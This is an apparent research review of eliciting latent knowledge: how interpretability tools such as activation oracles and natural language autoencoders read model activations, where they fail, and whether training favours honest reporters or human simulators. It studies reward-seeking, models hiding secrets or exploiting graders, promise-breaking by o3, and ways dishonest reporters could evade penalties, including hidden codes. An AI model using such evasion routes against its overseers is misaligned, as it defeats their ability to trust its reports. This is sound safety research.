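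| Size of autoencoder | Features in use | Content left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Half | about 1,530 | 17.6% |
| Standard | 2,864 | 14.9% |
| Double | about 4,850 | 13.1% |

Doubling the autoencoder from its standard size increases the number of features in use by 69% but reduces what is left unexplained by only 12%. If each further doubling removed another 12% of what was left, halving the unexplained part would take more than five doublings, or an autoencoder about 40 times as large. A translator that stored a meaning for every feature would therefore need many more meanings for a small gain in coverage. These figures all come from one small model, so they don't show whether larger models need more features or have more left unexplained.

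### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that has learned to answer questions about the original's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run the original on some text and record its activations. They then give the copy a prompt that contains a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder they add a recorded activation *v* to the copy's own activation *h*, after rescaling *v* to the same length:

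*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|

Training changes only a small set of added weights. The training set has about 1 million examples, or 65 million tokens. In around 600,000 examples, the task is to give the words just before or after the recorded activations. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, and 64,000 are questions about the instructions the original model was following.

The hardest tests involve secrets that never appear in the text. In one, a model has learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Overall, the oracles matched or beat the best competing method on three of four auditing tasks.

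They took little computation to train:

| Model | Training time | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10 GPU hours | H100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12 GPU hours | H100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90 GPU hours | H200 |

The number in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters, and both chips are Nvidia's. Meta reported about 7 million H100 hours for training the 70-billion-parameter Llama model itself. If we ignore the difference between the chips, training the oracle took about 1/78,000 of that time. An accurate oracle trained with this little computation would easily meet ARC's limit on added training computation.

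Between the smallest and largest of these models, parameters and hours both increase about ninefold. These figures can't establish a scaling law or show that translation takes a constant share of a model's training. A power law can pass exactly through any two points, and an hour on an H200 isn't the same amount of computation as an hour on an H100. The largest model also ran with 8-bit numbers and in batches four times as large.

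A more basic problem is that all three oracles learned from the same training set. With a fixed number of tokens, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, however hard or easy the translation is. To measure how the resources needed for translation grow, researchers would have to fix a standard of accuracy and find out how much data and computation each model needs to reach it.

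Nobody has shown that a million examples is enough for any model size. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues got better results from the full set than from 400,000 examples, and in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), accuracy was still improving at 951,000 question-and-answer pairs. Better data can also improve results without more computation. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained on 50 million tokens and raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The largest single gain came from new questions about what a model would go on to say in its reasoning.

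### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't need them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Their score is the share of the variance they recover:

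1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

For Gemma-3-27B, the further training took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU hours, and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. An oracle for a model this size would take about 34 hours to train if training time grew in proportion to parameters. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor.

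Running the verbaliser also takes a lot of computation. It is as large as the original model and writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing one token's activation takes roughly 500 times the computation the original model spent on that token. Christiano's illustrative translator needed only 0.1% as much computation as the predictor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe the activation at every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

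In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the cost of translation by describing the average of the activations over as many as 256 tokens. Averaging helped reveal that a model was making something up, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because their clearest signal was at a single token.

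### False statements in the descriptions

The descriptions mix useful information with a great deal that is unsupported. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One AI judge answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, using only the description. Another checked each claim in the description against the text.

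| Model | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The last column isn't quite an error rate, because a claim could be true of the model's internal state and still have no support in the text. But some claims are plainly wrong. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name and the description gave three other names. The larger models did better than the smallest, but four models from three families are too few to establish a trend.

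Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the problem to the score, which tests whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A false sentence can provide that information. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The wrong name could still point the reconstructor towards the right subject.

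Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative to test whether the reconstruction depended on it. In one released autoencoder, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims, which is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that matter. In small artificial settings, Dingeto also found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that only the paired reconstructor could use. Anthropic's autoencoders show little sign of such codes, since paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French hardly lowers the score.

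More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions truer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude, but Lek and colleagues found that in three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Zhang and Turner saw the plausibility of one autoencoder's explanations fall from 21% to 7.6%. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by rewarding true claims during the last 50 training steps, but when they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

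### What the descriptions have revealed

Despite these faults, the descriptions have helped researchers discover things that don't appear in models' output. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

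Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a more controlled test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the models that score AI answers, and to hide this. AI auditors then had to find this single motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, they succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in under 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

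The verbaliser in this test started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the same memory of the documents that described the flaws. It may have found the motive partly in its own weights, not only in the activations. The result also depended on the layer, since a verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

Bazzani and Mossing give some of the clearest evidence that the method can extract knowledge a model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this kind of test leaves less unreported knowledge to find in more capable models.

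Explaining behaviour has proved harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one example, renaming two variables in a piece of code reduced how often Gemma misdescribed what the code did from 26 of 30 attempts to 1 of 30. Oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not make the predictions any better than reading the transcript did. The natural language descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

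### Oracles that answer from the text

An activation oracle can answer many questions by recovering only the nearby text from the activations and answering as any good reader of that text would. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call this text inversion and design several tests to detect it.

In one test, a model worked on 25 pairs of maths problems, each with a complete version and a version missing a number the model needed. The researchers found 54 short passages, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted the model's reasoning on both versions. They gave the oracle the model's activations on each passage in both settings and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same classification in both settings for 53 of the 54 passages, so its answers varied with the words but almost never with the model's internal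 state. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete cases.

This closely resembles the human simulator's failure with the hacked camera. A text-inverting oracle converts activations into words and draws conclusions from those words, much as the simulator draws conclusions from the predicted video. Both can read the internal state and still discard everything in it that the visible evidence doesn't show.

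The oracle's training rewards this approach. In more than half of the examples, the oracle has to produce nearby words, and in many of the rest, the text itself contains the answer. An oracle that recovers the text gets these right, just as a human simulator gets every answer right on cases that people can label. Unlike a human simulator, though, the oracle doesn't have to imitate human beliefs, so it can give a better answer if it understands the text better than a person would.

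*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes the two steps explicit. One model reconstructs the text without seeing the question, and another answers from the reconstruction. This stops the wording of the question from influencing the reconstruction, but the second model can use only what the reconstruction contains.

Oracles don't always answer from the text, since they can recover secret words that never appear in it. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected the push before the model's writing visibly changed. Bauer and colleagues think the scoring method causes some of the poor results. On a test for flattery, an oracle that nearly always answered "no" had an accuracy of 0.50, but its probability of "yes" was higher for a flattering answer than for an ordinary one in 83% of comparisons. Jakkli and colleagues had measured 60%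 on a comparable scale with a larger model, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

### Blind spots and misplaced confidence

Training an oracle on the model it will later inspect might seem likely to improve it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained models to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained an oracle on each model's activations. In the clearest case, these oracles recovered their own model's word only 35% of the time:

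| Oracle's training | Exact word recovered |
|---|---|
| On the original model, with no secret | 94% |
| On a model with a different secret | 71% |
| On a model with the same secret | 35% |

A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information hadn't disappeared. One plausible explanation is that the word was in all of the oracle's training activations, so it never helped to decide between answers. A developer who trains a translator on a model with a constant hidden goal could have the same problem.

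Oracles also give no reliable warning when they are wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles that named the secret word correctly in 17–65% of cases. Each oracle's stated confidence had no useful relation to whether it was right. One stated 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one. When the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question, the most common answer came up 75% of the time for the question it had answered correctly and 10% for the one it had answered wrongly.

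Agreement between samples is therefore a better guide, though it takes 20 times as much computation per question. Bauer and colleagues used ten samples and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. If the auditor can list the possible answers, scoring each one directly works even better. The list for the SmartVault's owners could be just "yes" and "no".

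None of these checks would expose a human simulator. Agreement between samples can catch a guess, but a human simulator would give the same wrong answer every time. It would also assign that answer a high probability, because a person who saw the video would be confident in it too.

### Building the translator from the model itself

Oracles and verbalisers start as copies of the model they read, which helps to explain why they need so little training. Pretraining on human text has already connected many of the model's concepts to words, and the copy has those connections too. The 10 GPU hours cover learning to read activations in an unfamiliar place, but not the earlier training that formed the concepts and taught the model language.

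*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) measures what sharing a model is worth. It adds an observer to Qwen3.6-27B, a separate role that uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. The tests included detecting flattery, lies under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The score is the chance of ranking a case of misbehaviour above an innocent one:

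| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer with the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The two larger models were trained on the same examples but didn't share the assistant's weights, so the observer's advantage probably comes from access to the assistant's own computation. But reading a model's activations doesn't strictly require a copy of that model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses one model to read another's activations by training an adapter between them. If models converge on similar concepts, such adapters should stay small.

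Making the translator a copy of the predictor removes the mismatch between their concepts, but not the mismatch with ours. If the predictor can't connect one of its concepts to words, the copy can't either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility, with the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Other tools may be able to detect the trigger even when the model can't describe it.

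An oracle trained from a copy of the model it reads can inherit that model's faults as well as its gaps. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe …* reports that oracles trained from a model with an odd habit rarely identified that habit. An oracle can also inherit knowledge that makes its answers look better than they are. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what a Chinese model was concealing about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle revealed more when they gave it no activations, because it already knew the facts and its training had weakened the habit of hiding them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* distinguishes this from text inversion, since the oracle can answer from its own knowledge without the nearby words.

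The SmartVault's predictor would inherit much less. It forecasts video, and its training need not have taught it to use words. A copy would share its concepts but have no language to describe them. Developers would have to connect those concepts to language, and the figures for language models leave out most of that work.

### Concepts that the tests can't score

Every accuracy figure for these tools depends on answers that people already had. Researchers chose the secret words, took the authors' ages from a database and checked claims against a text they could read. None of these answers could include a concept that people lack. If a verbaliser described such a concept correctly, a judge comparing the description with the text would probably mark it as unsupported.

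The reconstruction score doesn't need labels, but it can't show whether concepts with no name were lost. The reconstructions recover 60–80% of the variance, and the remaining 20–40% could be noise, familiar details that didn't fit into 500 tokens, or unnamed concepts. Variance is also a poor measure of importance, because an important fact, such as whether a camera works, might account for very little of it.

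A verbaliser can fail to report information even when it is familiar and present in the model. In one of Dingeto's artificial settings, probes could recover certain facts 55–72% of the time, while the verbaliser stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Dingeto's remedy is to train the predictor itself to keep chosen facts readable by a simple probe, which can make its predictions worse. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, keeping 64 words readable raised the prediction error by about 0.01 nats per token, too little to distinguish from zero. Keeping 512 words readable raised it by 0.14–0.20 nats, equivalent to choosing among 15–22% more equally likely next tokens. Dingeto gave readability ten times as much weight in the 512-word case, so the two results don't show how the error grows with the number of words. The method also requires somebody to choose the concepts in advance, so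 the list can't include concepts nobody has yet.

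## Whether training picks the cheaper reporter

A human simulator that needs fewer bits or less computation than an honest reporter is dangerous only if training favours it. Training could produce a simulator even without an ontology mismatch, because Friedl and colleagues proved their impossibility theorem for an AI that shares all its variables with its developers.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

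The theorem concerns an agent that answers questions about its environment. The developers observe some of the variables and have to infer the others. For example, their weather reports may record temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine. An honest answer is the value that the agent itself considers most probable. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent's model contains the same variables as the world.
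- The agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes.
- An evaluator scores each answer against their own best guess. Their guesses are right throughout training but would be wrong in some situation outside it.
- Training is indifferent between agents that get the best possible score in training. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and giving the answer that the evaluator believes. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers satisfy both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal therefore gets a perfect score in training, and a training process that favors neither goal may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent will give the same wrong answer.

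Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. If every bug in the training set is easy to spot, an agent that predicts whether the code works and one that predicts the engineer's verdict will give the same answers. They will differ on code with a bug the engineer would miss.

Because the theorem assumes shared variables, proving the natural abstraction hypothesis would make an honest reporter easier to specify but would not guarantee honesty. Something would still have to make training favor the honest reporter.

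The theorem depends mostly on the indifference assumption, which is about what the developers know. If training reliably favours shorter or faster reporters, it is no longer indifferent, and the outcome depends on which reporter is shorter or faster.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the agent can learn to predict the mistakes, then under some technical conditions every agent with the best possible score is a simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the true answer can still be the best guess about what the evaluator will say. But an engineer who always overlooks one kind of bug rewards an agent for overlooking it too. An honest reporter then scores lower than a simulator, so a regulariser that only decides between reporters with equal scores is not enough.

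Economists have ways to make honesty the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. A reporter, however, has to stay honest after training, when no reward depends on its answers.

### Penalties aimed at the human simulator

Besides penalties on complexity and computation time, Christiano and colleagues considered three penalties on features that a human simulator should have and a translator should lack. For each of the three, they found a dishonest reporter that could avoid the penalty.

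One penalty grows with the amount of the predictor's computation that a reporter relies on, which discourages reading late variables such as the predicted video. Developers would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, since the reporter could otherwise read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself. The penalty fails in the case where the robber rigs the camera first, because a dishonest reporter can then stop reading even earlier than the translator.

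Several contestants tried to limit which variables a reporter could read. The Alignment Research Center replied that a fixed set might not contain the answer, because where a predictor stores facts could depend on the order in which it inferred them. Hiding variables at random might not help either. If a simulator needs far fewer variables than a translator, any selection large enough for the translator will probably be large enough for the simulator too.

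Developers could also penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, which would produce gibberish with a different predictor. A simulator only needs the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. The proposed penalty is the logarithm of the number of predictors the reporter works well with.

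A dishonest reporter could avoid this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and answering nonsensically when attached to any other, but the description would make the reporter longer. Suppose the simulator takes 20,000 bits, the translator takes 50,000, and the predictor takes *K* bits to describe (all invented figures). If the ordinary simulator works with nearly all 2^*K* predictors of that length, its penalty is about *K* bits. The version with the stored description has no penalty but is *K* bits longer. Both total about 20,000 + *K* bits, so the translator has the lower total if *K* is greater than 30,000.

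This condition is much easier for the translator to meet than being shorter than the simulator, since a large neural network usually takes far more than 30,000 bits to describe. Christiano and colleagues saw significant promise in the method when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they considered the typical case. The method fails when a predictor has a short description but a huge number of variables, as it would if it applied a few physical laws to every atom. Translation could then be long or slow while *K* stayed small.

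The remaining penalty is for inconsistent answers across inputs. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a thief repeatedly puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, raising the screen twice as fast each time. If the first attempt takes one second, the tenth takes about two milliseconds, so the screen can go up between two frames. An honest reporter gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. A human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine attempts but reports that the diamond is safe after the tenth.

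A person who compared the answers might notice the sudden change. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to give consistent answers across all the inputs that developers might compare, without information about which ones they would choose. Answering honestly might then take less computation.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest strategy can always pass consistency checks, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They also argue that looking consistent to people depends mostly on the human world model, so the computation required might not grow with the predictor. But they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the translator a large computational advantage. Of their three penalties, the one for inconsistency most directly challenges the assumption that imitation continues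 to take little computation.

### Rewarding answers that vary

Other contestants proposed rewarding reporters for answers that vary with the predictor's state. If a thief takes the diamond while a hacked camera still shows it in place, a translator's answer changes but a human simulator's doesn't, so the translator should get more reward.

The Alignment Research Center described a dishonest reporter that also earns it. This reporter works out which worlds are consistent with the video and how probable a person would consider each one. It then picks one of those worlds to describe, using the predictor's state as a random seed (a number that determines an otherwise arbitrary choice). If a person would think there was a 1% chance of theft, the reporter reports a theft in about 1% of such cases, regardless of whether one occurred. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but reveal nothing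 about the diamond. The reporter also needs little more than an ordinary simulator does.

A stronger version of the proposal rewards answers that are useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be hard for the second AI to use if it had limited computation. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, and if developers allowed only "yes" and "no", it could hide the code in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could leave out such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, there are other facts that the video doesn't settle. The Alignment Research Center treated the idea that such a code would take little computation as an additional pessimistic assumption, and it gave prizes to proposals that failed only under an assumption of this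 kind.

Another prize-winning idea was to train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors, penalising only the change from each reporter to the next. For a small enough predictor, the translator may well be the simpler reporter. Suppose a simulator takes 20,000 bits to write from scratch, and each new predictor requires 2,000 more bits of translation (again invented figures). The translator will eventually be longer than the simulator, but updating it will still take a tenth as many bits as replacing it with the simulator.

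This method fails if a predictor acquires a completely new way of making predictions, such as tracking gliders instead of cells in the Game of Life. The translator then needs a whole new part at once, and a simulator might be shorter than that part. Training could then produce a reporter that is honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and imitates people for the rest. So whether the translator grows gradually or in jumps may matter as much as its final length.

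The replies to these proposals all assume the worst case, in which imitation is much simpler and faster than translation. By the end of their report, Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure there was any fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Probes on models that answer wrongly

The Alignment Research Center worked out these penalties in theory. An early experiment tested a simpler question, whether a reporter trained where a model answers correctly stays accurate where the model answers wrongly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit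 is one too high. They trained eight base models on each of 12 tasks, which produced 96 models.

They fitted linear probes to the models' activations on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. A probe could score well in training by tracking either the truth or the model's upcoming output, because the two agree whenever the name is Alice. Friedl and colleagues' theorem depends on the same kind of ambiguity.

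Most probes tracked the truth. In the hardest test, they learned only from Alice's easiest questions and had to judge Bob's hardest. The score is the chance of ranking a true case above a false one:

| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's wrong labels | 0.53 |
| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct labels, in Alice's contexts | 0.87 |

The best method recovered 75% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores, or 89% when the questions didn't also become harder. A separate detector, trained without any examples of Bob's answers, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95.

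Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe performed nearly as well as at the best layer. Choosing an early layer is similar to penalising a reporter for reading late variables, and it worked in these models, even though the penalty has a worst-case counterexample.

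A linear probe has a very short description and takes almost no computation to run, so these results show that a short, fast translator can generalise well where one exists. They don't cover cases where the translator has to be long or slow. The models had only a little extra training to make them answer wrongly, and the questions were about familiar topics such as sums and capital cities. Even in this setting, varying the wording of the prompts lowered the average recovery for one model, Mistral 7B, from 63% to 41%.

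### Telling a model who is judging it

If a model learns to simulate its evaluator, evaluation-conditioned training is meant to make it simulate a better one. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training example. After training, they describe a stricter evaluator that never appeared in the training data.

In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model on political articles with progressive or conservative slants. The original model treated opposing views even-handedly in 82.0% of cases, and ordinary training lowered this to 49.8%. When the training examples named the slant and the final prompt asked for "UNBIASED" writing, the figure was 64.8%, recovering a little under half of the loss. Mismatched labels gave no improvement. A Claude model related to the one that wrote the articles judged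 the responses, so the researchers treat the result as only an indication.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model to judge whether a user's answers to one-digit sums were right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting one, where *s* represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt included its value as a label. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs that varied a lot, because three of them never learned to use the labels properly.

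The method had to extrapolate only a short distance. Rejecting a wrong answer was rewarded more in training whenever *s* was below 1, so training had already reinforced the right behaviour. The Alignment Research Center had considered a related idea in its contest. Developers would number their evaluators from least to most careful, then ask for an evaluator beyond the end of the list. The Center objected that the simplest solution is probably to model how the labels were produced, and that such a model would behave badly for an evaluator who could never have existed. These experiments don't test that objection, because careful people can add single digits and the idea of an unbiased article is familiar.

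The results are mainly about incentives, since neither experiment measured how hard it was to translate anything. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work that bears on how hard the search is. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the flawed labels of weaker ones and found that the strong models corrected some of the errors. They corrected more if they were first trained, unsupervised, on related material. If a model already has a clear version of the intended concept, training may therefore find that concept more easily than the pattern in the labellers' mistakes. This would help with familiar concepts, but not much when the predictor has no close counterpart to the human concept.

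### Reinforcement learning and the grader's wishes

A model may also learn to pursue high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed.

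Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could complete its coding task only by using it. The later version's behaviour depended much more on what the documents had said about the grader:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

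A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two.

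All this evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so this kind of training doesn't always produce it.

The difference may be due to how varied the training was. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more diverse training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to dominate, and enough diversity can make it dominant even if it is very rare at first. Training might favour a reporter that guesses what the labeller will say in the same way, since guessing is rewarded on every kind of question, while each human concept may need its own translation. This is only an analogy, because the model doesn't include reporters or translation.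 Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments.

The late version of o3 resembles the simulator in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, because its behaviour depends on what it thinks the evaluator wants. But the experiment doesn't test whether translation is hard, because the documents stated the preferences of both the grader and the leadership in plain English, and the model could understand either. Højmark and colleagues rely on the model's concepts closely matching human ones, since they expect any capable model to have clear concepts of its grader, users and developers. They warn that much more reinforcement learning could move a model's concepts towards ones that ordinary documents can't express. The incentive to please the grader and the difficulty of translation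 might then increase together.

### Keeping the predictor's concepts human

Developers could avoid choosing between reporters by training the predictor to use human concepts. They might give it a higher score when researchers can find variables for diamonds, robbers and cameras inside it. If the predictor relied on these variables to make its predictions, a translator would be short even if the predictor became very large.

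Under a crude version of this reward, the predictor might keep a readable variable for the diamond that has no effect on its forecasts, and make those forecasts using concepts that nobody can read. The reward would therefore have to depend on how the predictor uses its variables, and it is hard to define such a reward so that no predictor can earn it just by looking readable.

The constraint could also make the forecasts worse. If the most accurate predictor uses unfamiliar concepts, a predictor restricted to familiar ones will make more mistakes or need more computation. Christiano and colleagues require a solution to leave the predictor's performance nearly unchanged, so they can't rely on this approach in the worst case. A developer who accepted weaker forecasts could also lose business to competitors who didn't, unless they all agreed to the same restriction.

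Changing the reporter is much less risky than restricting the predictor's concepts, which affects every forecast the predictor makes. Suppose training the reporter takes 10% as much computation as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's training computation then adds about 9% to the total and leaves the forecasts unchanged.

The loss of capability might be small. In Dingeto's experiment with Pythia-160M, keeping 64 chosen words readable had no detectable effect on prediction, although a stronger requirement covering 512 words clearly made it worse. Further training on human judgments has also made some image models' concepts more human-like. Neither result shows how much capability the restriction would remove from a system that knows more than people do. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, an accurate predictor will use many human concepts anyway, and the restriction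 should do little harm. But if Yudkowsky is right, the loss is likely to be greatest for concepts about actions and values, where people most need honest answers.

Another approach would make translation useful to the predictor without limiting its other concepts. The Alignment Research Center discussed a design in which the predictor can hand part of its work to a second AI that reasons within the human world model. The reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms, the second AI draws conclusions from it, and the reporter translates those conclusions back. Honest translation could save the predictor some computation, but a human simulator would save none because it would already have done the same reasoning to produce its description.

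But the predictor could also get useful work out of the second AI if the reporter described a false world. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation. The reporter could describe a room where a computer is running that calculation and the output determines what happens next. The second AI would work out the result and send it back, even though the description had almost nothing to do with the vault.
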